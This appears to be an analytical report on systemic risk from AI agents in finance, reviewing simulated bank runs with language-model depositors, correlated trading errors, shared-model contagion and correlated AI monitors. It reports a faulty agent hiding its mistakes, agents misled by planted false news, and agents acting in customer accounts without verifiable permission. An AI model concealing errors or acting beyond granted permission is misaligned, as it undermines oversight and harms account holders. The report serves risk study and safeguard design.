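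AI models have changed quickly. Huang and colleagues' results come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and Sua and colleagues' second model, Qwen2.5-7B, dates from 2024. More capable models do not necessarily make teams safer. When Huang and colleagues rewrote one agent's instructions, performance fell by 11.4% in teams using GPT-3.5 and by 18.2% in teams using GPT-4o, because the faulty GPT-4o agent was better at hiding its mistakes.

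The most recent evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who used DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, none of which is among the strongest models of late 2026. Switching to the flat structure fixed between 19.3% and 27.0% of failed runs, while switching models fixed between 0.2% and 4.5%. The flat structure helped largely because it kept a spare copy of the evidence. If the only copy is lost, a better model cannot replace it. The choice of model could matter much more for errors made by the agents themselves.

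Most of the tasks also end before an error can reach any other work. At the help desk, an experiment that stops when the agent closes the request would record one failed task but miss the error in the weekly list of IT problems. That error might later lead the firm to spend money on the wrong repair.

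## AI agents in simulated bank runs and markets

In fault-injection experiments, researchers plant an error in a known agent, but a group of agents can also fail when none of them is faulty. For example, if depositors all withdraw their money to protect it, they can bring down a bank that could otherwise have paid them all. Researchers have studied this by having language models play depositors, lenders and traders.

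### Why a sound bank can fail

A bank keeps a small part of its deposits in cash and puts the rest into long-term assets. If many depositors withdraw at once, it has to sell assets early at a loss. That loss falls on the depositors who stay, so each has a reason to withdraw before the others do.

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulates a bank with 15 units of deposits. The bank holds 1.125 units of cash and 15.075 units of assets. Each unit of assets pays 1.131 if the bank keeps it to the end, but only 0.85 if the bank sells it early. If 15 depositors have one unit each, the bank can survive eight withdrawals, but a ninth makes it insolvent.

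| A depositor's choice | Payout if eight or fewer withdraw | Payout if nine withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1.114 | 0.82 |
| Withdraw | 1 | 1 |

For a depositor who decides only once, staying pays more on average than withdrawing if the bank's chance of survival is above about 61%, and less if it is below that. The bank starts with the same assets in both columns, and only the depositors' behaviour differs. If they expect a run, they withdraw, and their withdrawals cause the run.

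Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig described this logic in 1983. Rajan and Ruaño (2026) point out in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* that the theory allows both outcomes but cannot predict which will occur. Banks that hold back payments during an outage face a similar choice.

### Three games without a faulty agent

Fu, Xu and Ren built a test framework called FRAIL to see which outcome language models produce. It has three games:

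| Game | Players | Choice | The group fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 15 depositors, 12 rounds | stay or withdraw | the bank cannot pay a withdrawal or becomes insolvent |
| Debt rollover | 8 lenders, 7 rounds | renew a loan that is due or demand repayment | the borrower cannot repay or becomes insolvent |
| Crowdfunding | 15 backers, 9 rounds | pledge, wait or withdraw a pledge | the project has not launched by the deadline |

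Depositors all decide at the same time, but lenders decide in four successive batches as their loans fall due. Crowdfunding is more forgiving because a backer who waits destroys nothing, and a failed project refunds its pledges.

The agents only make decisions, while separate software keeps the accounts. In each round of the bank run, the software shows every depositor their own position and the bank's balance sheet from the end of the previous round. Depositors cannot talk to each other or see each other's individual choices. Each one reports a probability of withdrawing, from 0 to 100%, and the software uses it to draw the decision at random. The software then pays withdrawals first from cash and then from asset sales, up to 3.75 units per round, and checks whether the bank is still solvent. Unlike the banks in a replay of past payments, the agents can react to what has just happened.

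Fu and colleagues tested seven models, with one model playing every role in each run. The table shows how many of five runs ended well when the agents could not make agreements.

| Model | Bank survived | Borrower survived | Project launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 1 | 1 | 3 |
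| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| All models | 8 of 35 | 6 of 35 | 27 of 35 |

The group therefore failed in 77% of bank runs, 83% of debt rollovers and 23% of crowdfunding campaigns. No model did well in all three games. DeepSeek's agents always saved the bank but never the borrower, so success in one game does not reliably predict success in another. Five trials per model is also a very small sample. By the study's own confidence intervals, a model that failed all five could still have a true success rate of up to 43%.

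The borrower was especially fragile because two of the eight lenders could end the game in the first round. By the game's figures, if both lenders in the first batch demand repayment, the borrower has to sell so many assets at 70% of their value that it becomes barely insolvent. In 26 of the 29 failures, the borrower collapsed before its first assets matured in round 4.

Fu and colleagues chose values at which cooperation would succeed but failure remained possible, so the failure rates do not estimate how often AI depositors would ruin a real bank. The researchers say their results are not forecasts.

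### Locking the money in

Fu and colleagues then let the agents make commitments, which the software enforced. In one version, the bank, borrower or project founder offered to pay agents who promised to stay. In another, it asked for the same promise without offering payment. In the third, the depositors, lenders or backers formed their own coalition, which members could leave only after giving notice.

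| Measure | Bank runs that failed | Debt rollovers that failed | Crowdfunding campaigns that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 83% | 23% |
| Paid promises | 46% | 49% | 3% |
| Unpaid promises | 29% | 37% | 14% |
| Coalition | 26% | 43% | 14% |

Payment worked least well in the first two games, partly because the promised money added to the debts of an already weak bank or borrower. Banks offered payments sparingly, and depositors committed an average of 8.9 units, compared with 11.9 in coalitions.

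Some of the improvement follows directly from the lock. The bank can survive withdrawals of up to 8.48 units, so once depositors have locked in about 6.5 of the 15 units (43%), it can survive the withdrawal of all the rest. Coalitions locked in an average of 6.35 units in the first round alone.

Fu and colleagues argue that early commitments also reassured depositors outside the coalition. These depositors reported a withdrawal probability of about 20%; without any measure, the figure rose towards 53%. But they also saw a healthier bank, and the measures gave agents more recent information. The researchers acknowledge that their design does not separate the effect of information from that of commitment.

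The simulated bank also had no deposit insurance and could not borrow from a central bank. FRAIL therefore shows that binding promises can stop a run among these agents, but it does not show that a real bank would need them.

### Did the design cause the runs?

The instructions may have encouraged depositors to withdraw. In every round, depositors saw a reminder that heavy withdrawals "may indicate elevated risk", but none that a run can ruin a sound bank. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the lenders' instructions contained no such reminder and the borrower failed even more often.

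The random draw also makes runs more likely, because a depositor who reports even a small probability of withdrawing faces a new draw every round. If all 15 depositors reported just 7% every round, about 8.7 of them would have left by round 12 on average, and the bank would fail about half the time. Fu and colleagues chose probabilities because they show how worried an agent is and do not depend on reading a single word correctly. They mention direct choices as a possible further check.

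One of their robustness checks suggests that the draw only amplified a real tendency to leave. They gave the bank more cash and more profitable assets and repeated the test with four of the models. By the same accounting rule, this bank could have survived losing about 11.5 of its 15 units, but it survived only 3 of 20 runs. With less profitable assets and lower prices for early sales, it survived no runs without a measure and 15 of 20 with a coalition.

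The models were probably also trained on many accounts of bank runs and may be reproducing them, though DeepSeek's five successes show that not all models do so. A test that disguised the bank as something unfamiliar would help to show whether this is the cause. The cause may not matter much to a firm that uses such agents, since an agent that withdraws because a textbook describes a run still takes the money out. The greater difference from real life is that professional lenders have staff and internal limits that can stop an agent's decision before any money moves.

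### Depositors who read each other's posts

Textbook knowledge is a bigger problem for Rajan and Ruaño, who use language models in place of human depositors. They simulated the American banking turmoil of March 2023, when depositors tried to withdraw more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in one day. First Republic, another bank with many uninsured deposits, failed several weeks later.

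The simulation gives SVB, First Republic and a safer regional bank 50 depositors each. In every round, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini decides whether each depositor stays or withdraws, and it can write a post for the depositor. Its instructions state the depositor's tolerance for risk, whether insurance covers the deposit, and how far the depositor trusts the bank's figures and social media. Each round, the model also receives the bank's condition, the previous round's withdrawals and posts by connected depositors.

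Rajan and Ruaño based several of the settings on real data:

- The share of uninsured deposits was 93% at SVB and 68% at First Republic.
- A few accounts dominated the network of posts, as they did on Twitter in March 2023.
- Alarm about SVB spread to the regional bank only a fifth as strongly as to First Republic, based on how often people tweeted about each bank.

They also scripted part of SVB's decline, so its failure in the simulation reveals little. First Republic's failure is more informative. In the main language-model simulation, which was run once, SVB failed after losing 30% of its deposits and First Republic failed after losing 40%. The regional bank lost 6% and survived.

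Rajan and Ruaño switched the links between depositors on and off to find out what spread the run from SVB to First Republic. They did this in a separate set of 4,900 simulations, with 20 for each combination of settings.

| Active links | First Republic failed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| General alarm about SVB only | 5% |
| Network within each bank only | 5% |
| Shared depositors and other links between banks only | 20% |
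| Links between banks, and network within each bank | 65% |
| All three | 85% |

The panic reached First Republic through links between the banks, then spread further through the network among its depositors. Testing one type of link at a time would have missed most of the danger.

Rajan and Ruaño also report that First Republic usually survived if the setting for general alarm was below a tipping point of about 0.10. That is hard to reconcile with the table, where the bank failed in 65% of runs with the setting at zero. The finding that links reinforce each other is better supported than the exact threshold.

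The instructions explain some of the contagion. The single-bank version mentions a possible bank run and tells the model that a depositor is more likely to withdraw if neighbours are worried or many people withdrew in the last round. To address such concerns, Rajan and Ruaño compared the model's choices with those of people in a laboratory experiment. The model and the people both moved towards the safer bank as the risk grew, although people's choices varied more. Rajan and Ruaño also replaced the language model with a simple formula, which produced similar patterns.

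The second check supports the study's theory of how runs spread, but it makes the study weaker evidence about AI agents, because if a formula gives nearly the same result, that result comes mainly from the links and the bank's accounts.

### Traders who believe the same false news

Depositors in a run harm each other by reacting to each other's withdrawals. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studies a different problem, common-cause failure, in which traders make the same mistake because they think alike or read the same news.

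They first gave seven language models 64 trading situations and split each model's order into two parts:

*order* = *λ* · (*value of the share* − *market price*) + *residual*

The first part pushes the price towards the share's true value, and *λ* measures how strongly. The residual is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend or an analyst's opinion. If the residuals of *N* traders have variance *σ*² and an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average is

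(1 − *ρ*) · *σ*² ÷ *N* + *ρ* · *σ*²

Only the first term shrinks as more traders join. In Ross and colleagues' experiment, the variance was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging more models could not reduce it below 0.010.

The correlation was higher between models with better scores on general ability tests. It did not differ significantly between pairs made by the same company and pairs made by different companies, so buying models from several companies may do little to reduce it. The evidence for the link with ability is weaker than 21 pairs would suggest, because the pairs come from only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs. Several models may also respond sensibly to the same trend, so a shared residual is not necessarily a mistake.

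Ross and colleagues then placed three of the models, one at a time, in a simulated market for a single share with traders who bought and sold at random. When the information was sound, the models agreed with each other and were right, and prices came closer to the true value as language models replaced random traders.

In a second test, every agent read eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When the true value rose to $120 and the price was still near $100, an agent that believed the comments would value the share at less than $100 and sell. All the agents read the same comments, so their errors did not cancel out. With only language models trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders.

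The table shows results for markets without random traders. The study lists the Gemini model as Flash Lite in the first test and Flash in the second.

| Model | General ability score | Average pricing error, sound information | Orders in the right direction, false comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 72% | 1.33 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 2.10 | 42% |

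The most capable of the three models was misled the most. It also priced the share least accurately when the information was sound, because it traded more cautiously. Both results fit the study's title, but three models are too few to show that ability was the cause. All the traders in each market used the same model, so the study did not compare similar traders with equally capable traders that reasoned differently.

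The false comments also told agents to trade on the lower value, so the most capable model may have been the best at following instructions. Random traders are an unusual baseline because they ignore all news, so false news cannot mislead them. Human traders might have believed the comments too.

Ross and colleagues say it is an open question whether the same thing happens outside financial markets. They describe how it could happen in medical billing, where hospitals' agents might all inflate claims in the same way while insurers' agents all reject them, but they did not test this.

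### Agents with access to real accounts

On 16 November 2026, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr gave a speech called *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Barr warned that AI agents might notice a better interest rate or signs of trouble at a bank and automatically move their owners' deposits. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the same concern that month. Large banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable permission.

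Like Breeden at the Bank of England, Barr warned that similar models might all react to news in the same way. But generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading.

*AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026), a news report from Hong Kong's 信報財經新聞, adds that agents could shorten a bank run to minutes. It lists the safeguards Barr called for, including technical limits on what an agent can do and proof that the customer has agreed to a specific action.

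A bank run driven by AI agents seems unlikely soon. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, names technical hurdles and depositors' inertia as the main obstacles. But inertia would protect banks much less if many customers let agents move their money for them.

The simulations do not test the speed that worries Barr. Both cap withdrawals per round, at 25% of deposits in FRAIL and 10% in Rajan and Ruaño's study, so FRAIL's simulated bank and SVB in the other study each need at least three rounds to fail. FRAIL's rounds have no fixed length. In Rajan and Ruaño's simulation, a round represents about four hours, so even the fastest run on SVB would take around half a day.

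## Many agents built on one model: contagion models with a shared supplier

One language model played every depositor in the bank-run simulations, so we cannot tell from the results how much of the danger came from sharing a model. Tests in which one participant fails at a time cannot measure this either, because they miss shared weak points such as the computing firm in the Finnish cyberattack simulation or the Canadian banks' holdings of each other's securities as collateral.

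Three contagion models published between August and October 2026 deal directly with such common-cause failures. In each, many institutions or clients depend on the same AI model or vendor. Their results differ on how much damage that concentration does.

### Expected harm in place of expected loss

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, start from a formula that banks use for loans. Both are Federal Reserve economists, but they write for themselves. The bank formula is:

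*expected loss* = *probability of default* × *share of the debt lost* × *amount owed*

For an AI agent, they replace it with:

*expected harm* = *probability of a harmful action* × *severity* × *reach*

Severity is the damage that remains after the firm has detected and repaired what it can. Reach is the number of accounts, records or systems that the action can affect. The probability grows with the number of steps, *T*, that the agent takes before a person checks its work. If each step has a chance *h* of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful step is

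1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>

Suppose an agent that issues refunds takes 50 steps between checks, and each step has a 0.1% chance of being harmful. The probability of at least one harmful step is 4.88%. A wrong refund costs $1,000 per account, but the firm notices 80% of them in time and recovers the money in 90% of those cases, so its average loss is $280. If the mistake affects 20 accounts, the expected harm is 4.88% × $280 × 20, or about $273.

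Multiplying averages like this can be misleading, because an attack may worsen all three factors at once by making harmful steps more likely, hiding them from the people who could repair them, and giving the agent access to more accounts. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, the true average loss was $1,775 per session, while the product of the averages was $838. Attacks occurred in 3% of all sessions but in 98% of the worst 1%.

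### Why agents have no equivalent of capital

A bank's capital can absorb losses from any source, because both are amounts of money. Nagaraj and Lee find no equivalent for agents. In a single session, an agent might leak customer records, misdirect money and break a regulation, and these harms have no common unit in which to add them up. A firm's safeguards cannot replace each other either, since extra hours of human review will not restore a deleted database. Some harm, such as the leak of customer records, is also permanent, and no reserve is large enough to undo it.

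They replace the single capital figure with a set of acceptable combinations of safeguards. A firm might keep harm within its limits with extensive review and some ability to reverse actions, or with less review and tighter restrictions on what the agent can do.

The argument is weaker for financial harm. Nagaraj and Lee count an irrevocable payment as irreversible, but a bank also permanently loses some of the money from a defaulted loan, and its capital absorbs that loss. A bank could also hold capital against misdirected payments. The lack of an equivalent to capital matters more when an agent passes on wrong information, because the next agent has no reserve of correct information to offset it.

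### Why more agents do not remove a common error

Firms often respond to unreliable components by adding more of them. A firm could, for example, run several AI monitors and average their readings. As with the traders in Ross and colleagues' experiment, averaging removes only the part of the error that the monitors do not share. If a single monitor's error has a variance of 1 and the errors of any two have correlation *r*, the average of *N* monitors has a variance of

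(1 − *r*) ÷ *N* + *r*

which gives these results:

| Number of monitors | No correlation | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand monitors are about as useful as two independent ones. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a firm gains more from adding monitors that work differently than from adding copies of the same one.

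They illustrate the same effect for agents that can cause losses. To cover its recoverable losses in all but the worst 1% of outcomes, a firm with one agent would need $2,245. It would need $153 per agent with 256 independent agents, and $782 per agent with 256 agents on a shared model. The amount per agent therefore falls by about two-thirds even on a shared model, so they overstate the result when they say the shared model earns essentially no benefit from diversification. But beyond a certain number of agents, adding more on the same model no longer reduces the amount needed per agent.

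Adding agents may increase the risk they share if attackers choose their targets. Attacking a shared model is harder than attacking one firm, but a successful attack reaches every firm that uses the model. In one numerical example, an attacker seeking money prefers the shared model once 36 agents depend on it, and one seeking mainly to cause damage prefers it once five do.

### The threshold for spreading

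Failures can also pass from agent to agent through a dependency network. Nagaraj and Lee describe this with a single number:

*β* = *average number of links per agent* × *chance that a failure passes along a link*

If *β* is below 1, each failure causes fewer than one further failure on average and the outbreak soon dies out. If *β* is above 1, the outbreak can reach a share *S* of all agents, where

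*S* = 1 − e<sup>−*βS*</sup>

| Links per agent | Chance of passing along a link | *β* | Agents reached in a large outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 0.8 | no large outbreak |
| 4 | 30% | 1.2 | 31% |
| 4 | 40% | 1.6 | 64% |
| 4 | 50% | 2.0 | 80% |

Dividing the agents into separate groups limits the damage. With *β* at 2.0 and four equal groups, a failure that starts in one group can reach only 20% of all agents. An attacker who gets into all four groups can still reach 80%, so the groups also need separate passwords and suppliers.

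Agents can pass on a failure by persuasion as well as through software, and the two routes add up. If software links alone give a *β* of 0.8 and persuasion adds 0.4, the total is 1.2, and a firm that examined only its software links would wrongly think it was safe. This sum assumes that an agent persuaded to take a harmful action can then spread the failure by both routes. If it can only persuade other agents, the failure will keep spreading only if one of the two numbers exceeds 1 on its own.

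The threshold may be easy to cross. The lowest transmission rate that Xie and colleagues estimated inside small teams was 0.37 per round, at which three links per agent would be enough. But links between different firms' agents may pass on errors less readily. The formula also assumes random links, and failures can spread at a lower average number of links per agent when a network has a few heavily connected hubs.

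### Does only prevention help?

One of Nagaraj and Lee's examples extends the Fedwire cyberattack study. In the example, one institution settles a large share of payments between banks, and many AI systems that manage liquidity and payments operate through it. An attacker corrupts the institution's settlement records or disables it. If the AI systems trust the false records, they could send final payments based on wrong balances before anyone notices.

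Nagaraj and Lee argue that only measures taken in advance, not monitoring, can lower the common risk of irreversible harm. A bank could withhold an agent's authority to make certain payments, or an industry could limit its dependence on any one model.

They support this with a calculation for a single agent. In their worst scenario, an irreversible transfer of at least $50,000 occurs in about 0.59% of sessions. Even if each of these transfers were only $50,000, they alone would bring the average loss over the worst 1% of sessions to about $29,700, far above the firm's limit of $2,500. Typical transfers are larger, and in the simulation the average was about $148,000. Reviewing the transfers afterward cannot undo these losses, so the firm has to make the transfers impossible.

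Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the conclusion depends on the assumption that review never stops an irreversible action in time. If review stopped 90% of the transfers, the simulated average would fall to about $14,800, still well above the limit. Review would have to stop more than 98% of them to keep the rest from exceeding the limit on their own.

Another of their simulations is more favorable to prevention, because it assumes reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they examine. Even with as much review as possible, an irreversible transfer got through in 0.066% of sessions. At that rate, a firm with a million sessions a year would have about 660 such transfers.

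In a payment system, review differs from prevention partly in when it happens. A payment waiting in a queue is not yet final, so a person who checks it there can still prevent harm. Nagaraj and Lee count hard limits applied before a transaction goes through as prevention. For payments, their argument therefore supports moving checks to before settlement more clearly than it supports abandoning human review.

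They describe all their parameters as illustrative and took none from a real deployment. The formulas show which quantities matter, but a bank cannot learn from them whether its own agents are above or below the threshold.

### An AI vendor's compromise spreads through banks

Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, follows an attack from an AI vendor to the banks that use it. Leytes works at NICE Actimize, which sells banks software for detecting financial crime. The simulated system has four layers:

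- 60 AI vendors, the largest of which serves 194 banks
- 220 banks
- 1,400 exposures between banks
- the banks' customer accounts

In the vendor layer, compromises spread like an epidemic. Each day, a compromised vendor has a 10% chance of infecting any given vendor that serves one of the same banks, and an 18% chance of recovering. While compromised, it can impair the banks it serves, especially those that rely on it heavily. Each time this happens, the bank's impairment, measured from 0 to 1, rises by 0.10 to 0.35.

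Once a bank's impairment reaches 0.4, it causes losses at the banks exposed to it:

*loss* = *exposure* × 0.55 × *impairment*

A bank with a $10 billion exposure to another bank whose impairment is 0.5 therefore loses $2.75 billion. A bank fails if its total losses from other banks exceed 94% of its regulatory capital.

| Vendors compromised at the start | Banks impaired at the peak | Average loss ($ billion) |
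|---|---|---|
| One minor vendor | 12 | 0 |
| Ten minor vendors | about 27 | almost 0 |
| One vendor of medium importance | 71 | 194 |
| One of the most important vendors | 128 | 1,612 |
| Two of the most important vendors | 187 | 3,021 |

The number of compromised vendors was a poor predictor of the damage, since an attack on one important vendor impaired nearly five times as many banks as an attack on ten minor ones. On average, only about eight of the 128 impaired banks failed. Doubling the time vendors took to fix the problem raised the average loss from an attack on one of the most important vendors by 45%, to $2,342 billion.

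The loss rule is the least convincing part of the model, because an impaired bank imposes losses on other banks even if it has missed no payment and still has all its capital. In the payment outage tests, by contrast, a bank whose computers fail may be solvent and have more money than usual. Faulty fraud detection can cost a bank money, but it does not by itself reduce the value of the bank's debts, so the model probably overstates how quickly such a fault would bring down other banks.

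The epidemic rule is also doubtful. Leytes calculates that a compromised vendor would infect about 23 others before recovering, far above the threshold of one. This estimate assumes that sharing a customer is enough to spread an infection, although Leytes acknowledges that real attackers need shared code or login systems. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the simulations that began at a minor vendor, in which only about six vendors were infected at the peak.

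Leytes generated all the data from distributions chosen to resemble published descriptions of banks and vendors. No parameter comes from a particular country or company, and Leytes warns against reading any number as a forecast. The model treats stopped services, corrupted outputs and stolen data alike, so it cannot show whether banks would be harmed more by an AI vendor that stops responding or by one that gives wrong answers, even though agent teams notice a stopped service much more easily than a wrong answer.

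### AI-managed wealth: shared views and shared rules

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026), an independent researcher, separates two things that clients of AI wealth managers may have in common: the AI model that assesses each share, and the automatic rules that reduce risk when markets fall. The paper simulates agents that trade 20 large US shares for clients, using real returns from 1990 to 2022. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. In the main scenario, they manage 5% of the market.

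One provider accounted for 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. At the measured shares, two randomly chosen users have the same provider with a probability of 0.66. Kohli assumes that 60% of the variation in an agent's views comes from the model and the rest from the client's own circumstances, and that 48% of the model's part is common to all providers. The correlation between two agents' views is then

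0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49

Millions of clients therefore hold views as varied as those of about two independent investors (1 ÷ 0.49). Even if they were spread evenly across very many providers, the equivalent number of independent investors would rise only to about 3.5.

Concentration mattered a great deal when false information reached one provider's model for five days:

| Provider affected | Share of agents using it | Resulting fall in the share index |
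|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal providers | 10% | 0.19% |
| Largest provider to businesses | 40% | 0.67% |
| Largest provider to consumers | 80% | 1.05% |

When the same false information reached every provider, the index fell by about 1.2% to 1.3%, whether the market had ten equal providers or one dominant one. Using several providers protects the market from an error at one of them, but not from false information that reaches all of them.

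However, concentration did not increase forced selling of the whole market. Kohli measures this selling by how far the agents' own trades push down the index over five days, using the fall exceeded in only 1% of periods. That fall was about 1.4% in the main scenario. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones changed it by 0.2% of its value, well within the margin of error.

The agents' views mostly led them to move money from one share to another. If every agent preferred the same company, they would all buy its shares and sell others, with little effect on the index. The market-wide selling came from the risk rules. Half the agents cut their holdings when prices became more volatile, and 30% of agents halved theirs after losing 15%. They all watched the same market, so many sold at the same time, whichever model had formed their views.

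Changing those rules helped much more than changing providers:

| Change | Effect on forced selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | no measurable effect |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Daily limit on the agents' combined trading in stress | −35% |
| Different risk thresholds for different clients | −52% |
| The three changes to trading and risk rules together | −63% |

In a replay of 2020, agents managing 10% of the market deepened the fall in share prices by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 points with all three rule changes.

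Kohli presents this as a qualification of Nagaraj and Lee's account, and it does weaken their policy advice. Limiting dependence on any one model would not have changed the forced selling in Kohli's market, because the risk rules were the common cause. But the result does not contradict their mathematics, which shows that agents running on entirely different models can still fail together if they defer to each other more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee only conjecture that agents behave this way. Also, their claim that only prevention works concerns irreversible harm, whereas much of the price fall in Kohli's model fades as other investors absorb the sales.

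Kohli's finding follows partly from the simulation's design. The simulation assigns risk rules to agents regardless of their provider, so a dominant provider cannot make those rules more alike. If the AI models decided when to reduce risk, or if providers supplied the rules along with the model, concentration could increase forced selling. A test of AI agents should therefore record which rules they share as well as which model they run on.

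### How often different models err together

How much a second provider helps depends on how often the two models make the same mistake. Kohli's figure of 0.48 comes from the trading experiment by Ross and colleagues, in which averaging across models could remove only about half the variation. For a worse case, Kohli uses 0.78, the correlation Chen and colleagues found in 2024 between two leading models' measures of sentiment.

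These figures measure agreement, which includes cases where both models are right. They still give a sense of the stakes. Suppose a firm has one model check another's work, and each is wrong on 10% of requests. The probability that both are wrong on the same request is

0.1² + *r* · 0.1 · 0.9

where *r* is the correlation between their errors.

| Correlation between errors | Both models wrong | Share of the first model's errors that the second also makes |
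|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.48 | 5.3% | 53% |
| 0.78 | 8.0% | 80% |

The checker could catch fewer than half of the mistakes if errors were as closely correlated as the trading decisions, and at most a fifth if they were as closely correlated as the sentiment measures.

Nagaraj and Lee describe a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee that gives more direct evidence. Language models replaced financial professionals in a trading game that tests whether people copy each other. The models copied less than the professionals had, following their own information in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for people. Hansen and Lee then swapped the colours of the signals, so that red meant good news and green meant bad. The instructions still stated all the probabilities correctly, but about a quarter of the models' decisions became plain errors, such as buying on bad news. Hansen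 and Lee attribute these errors to the models having absorbed the human convention that red means bad. Models from different companies learn from much of the same human writing, so a checker from a second provider could easily make the same mistake.

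## Running the payment test on a network of AI agents

The models of shared suppliers use averages, such as the number of links per agent. A payment test follows one failure from participant to participant, so it needs a rule for what each participant passes on. Economists have had such a rule for banks since 2001. Applying it to a network of only four agents shows where it works and where it fails.

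### The rule for banks

Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, considered firms that settle all their debts to each other at the same moment. Each bank pays the smaller of two amounts: what it owes, and what it has plus what it receives. In symbols, adapted from Caccioli, Barucca and Kobayashi (2017), in *Network models of financial systemic risk*, bank *i* pays

*p*<sub>i</sub> = min(*d*<sub>i</sub>, *e*<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> *π*<sub>ji</sub> · *p*<sub>j</sub>)

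where *d*<sub>i</sub> is the bank's total debt, *e*<sub>i</sub> is its own cash, and *π*<sub>ji</sub> is the share of bank *j*'s debt that it owes to bank *i*.

How much each bank can pay depends on how much the others pay it. A program can start by assuming that every bank pays in full, then recalculate the payments until they stop changing. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a solution always exists and is unique under mild conditions.

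Suppose Shen's three banks owe each other the same amounts as before and have $2 million in cash each. In millions of dollars, the calculation runs as follows:

| | Ash pays (owes 25) | Birch pays (owes 10) | Cedar pays (owes 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | 25 | 10 | 20 |
| First recalculation | 25 | 10 | 12 |
| Second | 24 | 10 | 12 |
| Third | 24 | 10 | 11.6 |
| Final result | 23.3 | 10 | 11.3 |

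Cedar has $2 million of its own and the $10 million from Ash, so it can pay at most $12 million. That leaves Ash $1 million short. Ash then pays Birch and Cedar slightly less, which lowers Cedar's payment again. In the end, Ash has $7 million less than if everyone had paid in full, and Birch has $1 million less. Their combined loss of $8 million equals Cedar's net shortfall. Unwinding, by contrast, can cost the survivors more than the failed bank owed.

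The rule relies on debts that are fixed before anyone fails. *Simulating Stress Laws under Extremal Dependence* (2026) relaxes this by letting the debts change with the severity of the stress. The rule also relies on payments that can be added together, since a dollar from Birch is worth the same to Ash as a dollar from Cedar. When a bank cannot pay in full, the rule divides the loss among its creditors in proportion to what each is owed.

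Caccioli and colleagues point out that it also leaves out some things that matter for banks, such as debts that fall due at different times. It doesn't include the cost of failure itself either. In a later version by Rogers and Veraart, a failed bank recovers only part of the value of its assets, so the total loss can exceed the original shortage.

### When one agent stops

A help desk might have four agents. Agent A checks the firm's computer systems and reports which ones are working. Agents B and C each read A's report and an employee's request, then diagnose the problem. Agent D carries out a repair only if B and C agree.

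Suppose A stops at 9 a.m. and the help desk receives 10 requests an hour. The firm lets B keep working from A's last report for 40 requests and C for 20.

| Time | Requests B can still handle | Requests C can still handle | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m. | 40 | 20 | working |
| 10 a.m. | 30 | 10 | working |
| 11 a.m. | 20 | 0 | stops |
| 1 p.m. | 0 | 0 | stopped |

The basic cascade test works here almost unchanged. Each agent's stopping time is

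*time its first essential input stops* + *requests its reserve covers* ÷ *requests per hour*

The stored report serves the same purpose as a bank's cash. If A is back before 11 a.m., D never stops. The test also shows which reserve is worth increasing. If C could handle 40 requests with the old report, D would keep working until 1 p.m., but a larger reserve at B alone would make no difference.

The comparison with payments is imperfect because an old report becomes less reliable with time, whereas a dollar in an account is still worth a dollar hours later. If the payroll system breaks down at 10 a.m., B and C will not learn of it from a report written before 9. By using that report, the firm may keep its help desk running but replace a visible outage with a hidden error.

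Adding up what a participant receives also fails for D. After 11 a.m., D receives one diagnosis instead of two and does nothing, whereas a bank that received half its expected money could still pay part of its debts. *Clearing Sections of Lattice Liability Networks* (2025) offers a more general framework in which Eisenberg and Noe's rule is the special case where each participant adds up what it receives. D's rule would have to take the minimum instead of the sum.

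### When one agent is wrong

Suppose instead that A keeps running but wrongly reports that the payroll system is working. An employee writes that payroll will not open. B and C may notice that A's report is wrong, perhaps because the employee mentions that colleagues have the same problem. Each misses the error 40% of the time and then diagnoses a forgotten password.

How often D acts on the error depends on whether B and C miss it in the same cases. The formula for one model checking another's work, with an error rate of 40% instead of 10%, gives these results:

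| Correlation | Both miss it, and D resets the password | They disagree, and D does nothing | Both notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 24% | 48% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

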